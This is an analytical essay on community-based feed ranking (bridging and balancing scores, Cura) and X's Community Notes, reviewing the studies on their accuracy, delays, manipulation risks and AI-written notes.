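Cura gives each forum one feed, but most people belong to several groups, such as a town, a profession and a church. Weyl and colleagues want a single feed to reflect all of them. They define a community by declared membership or by a cluster of shared attitudes. The platform could identify communities from follows, memberships, likes, viewing habits or the language of people's comments. The overlap between two communities also counts as a community, such as Sikhs in Boston.

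After a cluster is found, it becomes active only if someone whom the platform accepts as a legitimate representative comes forward to run the community's account and enough of the proposed members agree to join. For a town, the representative might be the council's communications office. A movement such as #MeToo has no obvious representative, so it would go on a list of communities waiting for someone to claim them.

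Every post in the feed would carry a label about at least one of the user's communities. A bridging post is one that a community's main subgroups all accept, and its label might read "Americans agree on this". A balancing post represents one side of a dispute within the community, and its label might read "Americans are debating this". Clicking the second label would open a summary of the arguments, along with posts from other sides. A post might be bridging among Republicans but divisive among Americans as a whole, and its labels would show both.

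The distinction comes from a 1947 American report on press freedom by the Hutchins Commission, which wanted newspapers to separate widely accepted news from opinion and to represent opposing opinions fairly. Weyl and colleagues apply the same principle to thousands of overlapping audiences.

They hope that labels will correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. A viral post can look like the view of a whole country when only a narrow group supports it, and people may keep quiet about opinions that most of their neighbours share. Brady and colleagues found such mistakes among Bluesky users with an engagement-ranked feed, but their experiment did not test labels.

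### From approval to a place in the feed

Each post gets a score in each community:

**score = interest × the higher of its bridging and balancing scores**

The feed then combines a person's communities:

**share of attention ∝ sum of (devotion × community weight × score)**

Devotion is how much a user cares about a community. Users can set it themselves, and it also adapts to what they engage with. The community pays for part of the community weight. A personal term also covers posts that bridge a user's own communities, such as a religious group and a political party that often disagree.

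Take a woman who is equally devoted to her town and her gardening club. Leaving out the personal term, suppose the feed has two posts:

| Post | Interest | Bridging score | Score | Share with equal weights | Share if the town doubles its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town's new footbridge | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 75% |
| Club's pruning guide | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40% | 25% |

When the town doubles its weight, the pruning guide's share falls by more than a third, even though she is just as interested in it.

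The first formula can also rank rage bait highly. The interest score comes from people's interactions, so engagement still affects the ranking. The formula multiplies interest by the higher of the bridging and balancing scores, so a post can do well by being strongly typical of one side. Suppose an insult about the bypass scores 0.9 for interest, 0.1 for bridging and 0.8 for balancing. It gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and ranks above the footbridge post.

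The platform would label the insult as part of a debate and link it to posts from the other side. But those posts could be insults too, and the formula doesn't rank calm arguments above furious ones. One fix would be to lower the balancing score of abusive posts.

### Who decides where the line falls

The result of bridging depends on which groups the platform chooses. If the town forum divided its members by the side of the river they live on, with 30 people from A and 20 from B on each side, approval on each side would match pooled approval: 22% for the rage bait, 62% for A's favourite and 60% for the shared-interest post. The lower-of-two rule would then put A's favourite first, even though nobody had changed their mind. A platform that wanted to promote the bypass could do so just by dividing members this way.

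Weyl and colleagues warn against accepting any method of finding communities uncritically. They propose asking people before adding them to a community and letting members vote to replace its representative, with a threshold high enough to deter short-lived pressure campaigns. These safeguards let people leave a badly drawn group or remove a bad representative, but give them little influence over the subgroups inside a community, which determine whether a post counts as bridging.

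Cura makes it easier to see whose taste shapes the feed, because an administrator names the curators. The Cura paper argues that online communities already follow the taste of their most active voters, and that an open choice is better than a hidden one. It acknowledges that curators could suppress minority views, and suggests that communities elect their curators.

### Minorities inside a group

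Suppose the pool's new opening hours end its sessions for disabled swimmers, ten of whom belong to group A. None of the ten likes the cheerful post about the new hours. If 36 of the other 50 people in A like it, approval in A is still 60% and the post still comes first. Treating the ten as a separate group would cut the post's lowest approval to zero, but it would also let ten people out of a hundred block any post.

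Weyl and colleagues measure agreement across only two to seven main subgroups in each community. This avoids giving every small group a veto, but groups outside the main ones have much less influence over what counts as shared ground. Such a group could register as a community and have its own posts and labels, although these would help its members more than they would change what everyone else sees.

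Pooled approval has the same problem on a larger scale. In one test of Cura, He and colleagues mixed posts from six political forums and compared the choices of different curators. The approval of randomly chosen users correlated at 0.88 with that of curators from the Liberal forum and at 0.00 with that of curators from the Conservative forum. Most users of this mixed community leaned left, so randomly chosen curators produced a feed that the left liked but that hardly reflected which posts the right would enjoy.

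### Too few votes

The groups that most need their own feed may have the least data. He and colleagues recommend at least five votes from each curator and about 2,000 from each community. In a science forum with only 137 votes, their model did no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time for users with one recorded vote and 73% of the time for users with ten. A feed meant to represent quiet members would therefore rely on some of the model's least accurate predictions.

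Votes also don't show whether a community dislikes a post because it is rude, because it is off-topic or because everyone has already seen it. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* proposes feeds run by communities but doubts that existing reactions can steer them towards a community's values. It suggests adding written instructions, which could specify what members object to. Members would still need to agree on the instructions.

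The shortage is worse for short video, because few viewers vote and watch time is a poor substitute for approval. Weyl and colleagues want platforms to collect both positive and negative reactions, for example by adding a thumbs-down button. They also suggest detecting signs of outrage in how people watch or comment. On TikTok, either signal might be more informative than another prediction of watch time, if it can distinguish anger at a video from anger at its subject.

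### Privacy and fake members

To rank for groups, a platform has to know or guess who belongs to them, and some of the most socially important groups are religious or ethnic. Group labels on posts can also reveal a user's membership to other people. If a teenager's feed labels a post as popular among gay people in their town, anyone who sees the screen may learn that the teenager is gay before the teenager has told them.

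Weyl and colleagues suggest that platforms share only totals with communities, keep each person's reactions private and let people hide memberships from other groups. Totals protect people less in small communities. If all four members of a community approve of a post, the total reveals how each of them voted. People may also harass curators over unpopular choices. Weyl and colleagues recommend having several curators for contentious subjects and letting auditors see individual votes without publishing them.

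Privacy conflicts with the need to keep out impostors. In the town forum, 17 fake members of B could put A's favourite first under the lower-of-two rule by all approving of it and rejecting the shared-interest post. Then 25 of B's 57 listed members would approve of A's favourite, and 24 would approve of the other post. Checking identities would make this harder, and Weyl and colleagues propose credentials such as proof of club membership. But a support group for people leaving a strict religion may not want a list of its members to exist.

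If the platform infers groups from votes, impostors first have to vote like real members of B, and those votes give B some help. Cura has a similar defence, since people whose votes don't match the curators' gradually lose influence. The Cura paper says that a small number of manipulators wouldn't change the system's predictions. In the paper's simulation, however, when voters whose past choices closely resembled a curator's all voted the opposite way, the prediction eventually flipped and was nearly always wrong. A patient attacker could build up trusted accounts and use them together.

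### Feeds that offend nobody

Any rule that rewards wide approval may favour posts that nobody could object to. If someone added a picture of a sleeping cat to the town forum and 70% of each group approved, it would rank above the opening hours under the lower-of-two rule. More useful posts could also rank lower. *Community Notes* makes this point about the notes on X, where bridging may neglect contentious claims that people could fact-check.

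Weyl and colleagues have two partial answers. The first is to multiply a post's bridging score by its interest score, which holds back posts that everyone accepts but nobody cares about. A post with a bridging score of 0.9 and an interest score of 0.2 gets only 0.18. This may not hold back the cat post, which may score well on interest. The second is to include balancing posts, which make room for disagreement. Weyl and colleagues accept that bridging and balancing compete for the same space, and recommend that platforms not push either too far.

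A widely approved post can also be false. In *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?*, Prithvi Iyer (2025) asked about misinformation that unites a group. Thorburn replied that such misinformation would have to compete with posts that bridge a user's other communities, and that labels would show which groups accepted it. That would help against a rumour confined to one political party, but less against the herbal tea video if viewers in the gardening club, the church and the town all believed it, because the labels might then show approval from all three.

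### Groups that drift apart

Separate feeds for A and B would give each group more of what it likes and less reason to meet the other. The risk is greater if curators share one outlook, and He and colleagues give the example of a beauty forum that encourages extreme dieting. They suggest choosing curators with different views, showing members how narrow their feed is, and letting good posts travel from small communities to larger ones.

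Some separation is useful, though. People recovering from an eating disorder may need a place without dieting advice, and requiring keen dieters to approve posts there would defeat the purpose. A well-curated feed of their own is probably better for them than a bridging one.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* replies that people who have to write down their community's values are less likely to end up in an echo chamber without noticing, though they could still choose one deliberately. Weyl and colleagues rely more on overlapping memberships, since two people who disagree about the bypass may belong to the same choir. This works best where people mix. If nearly everyone in the choir supports the bypass, serving the choir as well as group A adds little variety.

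Stronger communities aren't always better for society, either, and a feed that helps people organize will help them whatever their cause. Weyl and colleagues cite research finding that the Nazi party in interwar Germany tended to consolidate power faster in regions with more social capital (stronger ties between people).

### Who pays for shared ground

Under the proposal, communities pay each time the platform shows their members a post that brings them together or represents their disagreements fairly. Individuals can subscribe to raise the weight of their personal term. Communities and individuals can also accept advertising instead of paying. Some of the money goes to the people who made the posts.

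This design assumes that communities will find it worth buying. In their essay about it, *Building A Prosocial Media Ecosystem*, Weyl, Tang and Mchangama argue that public, non-profit and government media already spend billions a year promoting social cohesion, and that platforms could do this more effectively. They also expect advertisers to pay more to reach people who know that others are watching too, as advertisers do during the Super Bowl.

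But a ranking that sells weight favours groups with money. In the earlier example, the town took attention from the gardening club by doubling its own weight. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that large, established communities could pay more and that this might hold back marginalized ones. They reply that the imbalance would at least be visible, so anyone worried about it could invest in weaker groups. They add that platforms would have a commercial reason to support new communities as future customers, much as makers of operating systems help software developers. That makes sense for groups likely to have money one day, but it is less convincing for refugees or the long-term unemployed, who may need a permanent subsidy.

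Payment also creates a conflict of interest for representatives. The design lets them sell advertisers "standing", the reputation that gives a new post its initial attention. They can't simply pick the posts their members see, because scores depend on members' reactions. But a representative could use the income to pay for a higher community weight or to keep the account running, while members see more posts they didn't choose. Weyl and colleagues say platforms should disclose payments that affect what people see. Members might also need the right to reject a deal.

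### What nobody has tried yet

The essay by Weyl and colleagues calls its ideas "proven, tested strategies" that helped make Taiwan less divided. The longer paper describes the full design as "speculative and untested", which is more accurate. Taiwan used tools such as Polis to find common ground on specific policies among people who had come to discuss them. This is encouraging evidence for bridging in consultations, but it doesn't show what happens when people open an app to relax, or whether a church would pay for a place in their feeds.

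Cura has more evidence behind it than the payment and labelling scheme, but He and colleagues tested it on past votes. In a live community, people might vote less if their votes seemed to have no effect, or leave if their posts never left backstage. Those who stayed might start writing for the curators.

Weyl and colleagues propose starting with small experiments. TikTok or Instagram could show people which communities the system has placed them in and see whether they correct the list. X could label some posts and measure whether users become more accurate about what other groups believe. According to Iyer, Thorburn said that some platforms had expressed interest.

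The usual test on randomly chosen individuals wouldn't work well for the labels. A label shows a user that other members of their community are seeing the same post and label, which is only true if those members have the feature too. A platform would need to give the new feed to every member of some randomly chosen communities and compare them with communities that kept the old one. It could also charge some of the communities and not others, which would show whether they value the service enough to pay for it.

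## Whether group judgement can sort true from false

Every group might approve of the herbal tea video, so to catch videos like it, a platform needs judgements about accuracy as well as taste. One way is to ask people about a proposed correction instead of the post itself. X does this with Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts, and X uses bridging to decide which notes everyone sees.

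### How a note reaches the public

Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A model then separates a note's general helpfulness from the support it gets because of its viewpoint. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, gave the formula for predicting how a particular user will rate a particular note:

**predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n**

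A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The terms are:

- μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this user is compared with other raters.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. The model learns both from patterns in the ratings. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note that the other terms can't explain. It decides whether X shows the note.

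The model looks for the values that make this total, added up over all ratings, as small as possible:

**(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)**

The last two parts penalize large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can.

In the 2022 version, X showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if i_n was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needed more ratings. Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1:

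| Note | Raters at +1 who find it helpful | Raters at −1 who find it helpful | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan, rated by both sides | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Partisan, rated by one side | 100% | No ratings | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |
| Accepted by most people on both sides | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

These values match the average ratings exactly. Where several combinations would do so, these have the smallest penalty. An earlier version of Birdwatch required only that 84% of ratings be "helpful". That rule would have shown the note that only one side rated and hidden the one that both sides accepted.

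The system also removes unreliable raters. It makes a provisional decision about each note, drops raters whose early ratings matched those decisions less than 66% of the time, and runs the model again. Together with a similar check on note writers, this removed about half the raters in the pilot. This filtering keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

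Requiring agreement makes it hard for one side to push a note through, but a small group may still be able to block one. Stafford's *The better algorithms of our nature* describes an investigation by the publication Indicator suggesting that a handful of accounts coordinated to keep notes off posts by Britain's Conservative Party.

### Whether the notes are right

The formula has no term for truth. The method works only if people who disagree politically agree more easily on correct notes than on incorrect ones. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes don't have to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

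In a survey of Twitter users in April 2022, people who saw a note chosen by the model were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet's main claim. This shows the notes were persuasive, but a convincing false note could have the same effect.

Direct checks of accuracy are encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Note writers can draw on a great deal of published research about vaccines, but they have much less to work with when checking a claim about an explosion that happened the day before.

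*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects. It compared notes with Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts:

| Grok's verdict | Posts that got a critical note | Of those, posts where X displayed one | All posts with a displayed critical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 25.4% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| True | 10.0% | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Posts judged false were about 4.5 times as likely as posts judged true to end up with a displayed note, because volunteers wrote more notes on false posts and raters approved a larger share of them. Of the notes displayed on true posts, 37% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim, so these weren't mistakes.

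Suppose a feed contains 1,000 false posts and 1,000 true ones. At these rates, about 70 of the false posts and 16 of the true ones would have a displayed note. A post with a note would then have an 81% chance of being false, compared with 49% for a post without one and 50% for all posts in the feed. A displayed note is therefore useful evidence that a post is false, but readers can infer almost nothing from the lack of one.

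Grok makes mistakes too, and it writes many of the notes on X. If the sample includes some of those notes, part of the match between notes and verdicts may arise because Grok produced both.

### Most notes arrive late or never

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that X displayed only 10.1% of the notes people wrote. The displayed notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. On average, half the reposts that these posts received in their first 36 hours came within the first 6.25 hours.

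Health notes are no faster. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it. About 88% of the health notes never got enough votes for a verdict.

Notes do slow a post down once they appear. Chuai and colleagues estimated that they cut later reposts by 62%. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method, comparing each post that got a note with a blend of similar posts that didn't. They also calculated the effect over a post's whole life:

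| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The gap between the two columns shows how much the delay reduces the notes' effect. It implies that about three-quarters of the reposts and three-fifths of the views these posts would have received came before the note.

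For video, the small effect on views is the most worrying result, because someone can take in a false medical claim by watching a video without reposting it. People who watch after a note appears may be less likely to believe the claim, but those who watched earlier may never see the correction.

Notes don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the people they correct, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction and found no overall change in how much people posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts then posted about 10% more than similar accounts whose notes X hadn't displayed.

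### Software that writes for approval

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still rate them. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, this helped raise the number of notes displayed daily by 86% in about a year. One system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. It also wrote the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers.

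The Community Writer's developers train it on notes that people found helpful, and it discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. It also searches for sources, which should help with accuracy. But its measure of success is the raters' approval, so if raters share a mistaken belief, the system could learn to write notes that fit that belief. In their evaluation, Miller and colleagues counted helpful ratings but didn't check whether the notes were true. Someone should repeat the vaccine study with AI-written notes.

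### What is harder with video

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied 86,131 pairs of notes and video posts on X. They sorted them by what was wrong with the footage:

| Type of video | Share of pairs | Median wait for a first note | Posts on which raters reached a verdict | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage, misleading context | 75.6% | 9.1 hours | 30% | 71% |
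| Edited footage | 9.3% | 9.8 hours | 30% | 71% |
| AI-generated footage | 12.8% | 11.3 hours | 36% | 81% |

People took longer to write notes on AI-generated videos, but raters then agreed about them more often. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws in the footage make these videos easier to judge. That advantage may not last, since their tests on still images found that detection software got worse at spotting fakes as image generators improved. The data also covers only videos that somebody questioned, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone.

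All three categories concern whether the footage is what it appears to be. The herbal tea video shows a real man and is unedited, so a rater has to listen to what he says and look it up, which takes longer than finding the original of a recycled clip. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well notes handle false spoken claims, including the health claims that fact-checkers often found on TikTok.

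A single clip can also contain many claims. If a three-minute video makes ten statements about blood pressure, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A note on X has 280 characters, enough to correct one or two errors, and raters need to watch the whole video to know whether the note corrects the important ones.

Clips also lose their context as they move between platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a synthetic clip of a huge explosion that first appeared on a YouTube channel specializing in such scenes. People reshared it on TikTok and elsewhere as real footage from Iran.

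X can already show an existing note on other posts with the same image or video. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) tested whether notes from X could also help on Bluesky. Of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready, so they could have carried a correction from the start. But more than a quarter of the matches made by software were wrong. The test also covered only claims made in text, so it left out 398 of 864 pairs of posts and notes because the notes depended on attached images or video.

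### Five feeds and six questions

Community Notes uses group judgement to choose corrections. Burton's experiment, mentioned earlier for its finding about engagement and inaccurate beliefs, used group judgement to choose which posts people saw. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) first reported the results, and a longer version followed in 2026.

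In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. They could upvote, downvote or pass on each post. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that later proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

In the second stage, 995 other people stated their belief about each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings:

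- **Random** showed any three posts.
- **Engagement** showed the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalized engagement** showed liberals the posts that liberals had most often voted up, and did the same for conservatives.
- **Bridging** showed the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **"Intelligence"** showed the posts that the other side had voted up and the person's own side had passed over. The aim was to show people inconvenient facts.

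The researchers then drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. The table gives the chance that a group with one feed did better than a group with another, so 50% means no difference:

| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus | Intelligence: more accurate group average | Intelligence: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
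| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement ranking but less than the other three feeds, including random posts. Intelligence ranking improved accuracy compared with three of the feeds, but ordinary engagement ranking was clearly more accurate. Burton says in the University of Copenhagen's release that intelligence ranking was more accurate than engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures that is true only of personalized engagement ranking. The abstract of the later version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), describes the support for both alternatives as partial.

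People's opinions of the feeds were a poor guide to what they learned. They rated the personalized engagement posts the most insightful, although that feed did worst on both consensus and accuracy. They rated the ordinary engagement posts the least civil, but that feed did better on accuracy than the feed designed for accuracy.

Three forecasts are too few to establish which ranking is most accurate in general. Two of the three turned out false, so a feed that made people more doubtful about everything would have scored well on both. Each feed also had only about 200 participants, who were each counted in many of the 10,000 groups. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development says the effects varied greatly by topic. The experiment is better evidence that ranking can change beliefs than that any of these formulas would make a real feed more accurate.

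### Why agreement and accuracy came apart

Burton and colleagues measured consensus by how much people's answers varied, and accuracy by how far the answers were from the truth. A group can improve on one without improving on the other. Suppose two people put the chance of a record July at 40 and 80. July did set the record, so the right answer was 100:

| Answers | Variance (lower means more agreement) | Squared error of the average (lower means more accurate) |
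|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80, before reading | 400 | 1,600 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 60 and 100 | 400 | 400 |

In the second row, the pair agree completely and are further from the truth. In the third, they disagree as much as before, but their average is much more accurate. The experiment measured consensus only on matters of opinion and accuracy only on forecasts, so it can't show how often real groups end up like the pair in the second row.

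Votes also depended heavily on what people already believed. Participants voted up 57% of posts that matched their existing view and 24% of posts that contradicted it. Adding up such votes shows which beliefs are common, whether or not they are true.

The bridging rule ranked posts by how evenly their upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, regardless of the total, so a post with 20 from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives. Some of its choices may have been posts that few people on either side liked, which could help explain why it did no better than chance. A rule requiring substantial approval from both sides would be a fairer test of bridging.

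Community Notes requires more than balance, but it has trouble with mistakes that both sides share. The 2022 model placed every rater on a single scale of viewpoint, which in practice mostly separated political camps. Belief in herbal remedies may not follow party lines. If raters on the left and the right both trust a herbal tea, both could rate an accurate note about it poorly, and the model would have no partisan disagreement to correct for. Adding more raters wouldn't help if they made the same mistake.

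### Crowds, fact-checkers and trusted sources

In laboratory studies cited by Slaughter and colleagues, groups as small as 15 people could identify misinformation as accurately as professionals. Crowds can also check far more posts than professionals can, and people who distrust experts may accept a crowd's judgement more readily. In surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues, half of American adults and 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased.

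But results on accuracy are mixed. Wojcik and colleagues mention one study in which well-informed laypeople did worse than professionals even with algorithmic help, and another in which a large enough panel of such laypeople outperformed three journalists. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) says that crowds still lag behind experts in many cases and can favour popularity over truth. Unlike people in a laboratory, volunteers on X choose what to rate, so dull but dangerous claims may get little attention.

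Professional fact-checkers are better suited to claims that need investigation, because they can trace footage to its source, ask a specialist and publish their evidence at length. Arora and colleagues point out that their fact-checks usually restate the claim and carry a date, whereas a note may make sense only beside the original post. However, there are few professional fact-checkers, and they work slowly.

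The two methods also depend on each other. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes on well-known false claims often cite fact-checkers. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced its own notes. If that leaves fewer fact-checkers at work, the volunteers who write notes will have less to cite.

Source ratings are the fastest option, because a platform can use them before anyone has voted on a post. They may also cause less political argument than expected. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which people on the left and right largely agreed about which news sources were reliable, even when told their answers might affect a feed's ranking. Source quality influences crowds too. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that notes citing neutral, high-quality sources get higher helpfulness scores.

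But source ratings are little help with health videos from strangers. Adding reliable news to feeds also didn't detectably raise people's knowledge in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

### Adding accuracy to a feed people asked for

A feed built on stated preferences could score each video by multiplying how well it fits a person's request by the estimated chance that its main claims are right. Suppose a woman asks for health advice to share with her parents. The herbal tea video fits her request well (0.9) but has a 20% chance of being right, so it scores 0.18. A pharmacist's video fits less well (0.7) but has a 90% chance of being right, so it scores 0.63 and ranks first.

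That chance is hard to estimate while a video is new. A professional fact-check of the same claim would be strong evidence, and so would a displayed note. If neither existed, the feed could use the maker's record, but it shouldn't treat the lack of a note as a good sign.

Replies might flag misleading posts earlier than notes do. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of 1,841 misleading posts had a reply disputing or checking the claim before anyone wrote a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a larger study in which nearly all misleading posts got such a reply within two hours, while notes took an average of 24 hours to appear.

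Those percentages come from posts already known to be misleading, so they don't show how often people "debunk" something true. Fifty opponents of vaccination could easily fill the replies to an accurate video with false corrections. A platform would do better to use such replies to decide which videos to check first than to lower a video's rank automatically. It could also wait to recommend a disputed health video more widely until someone had checked it. An accurate video might lose a few hours of attention, which seems acceptable when the alternative is that people stop taking their medicine.
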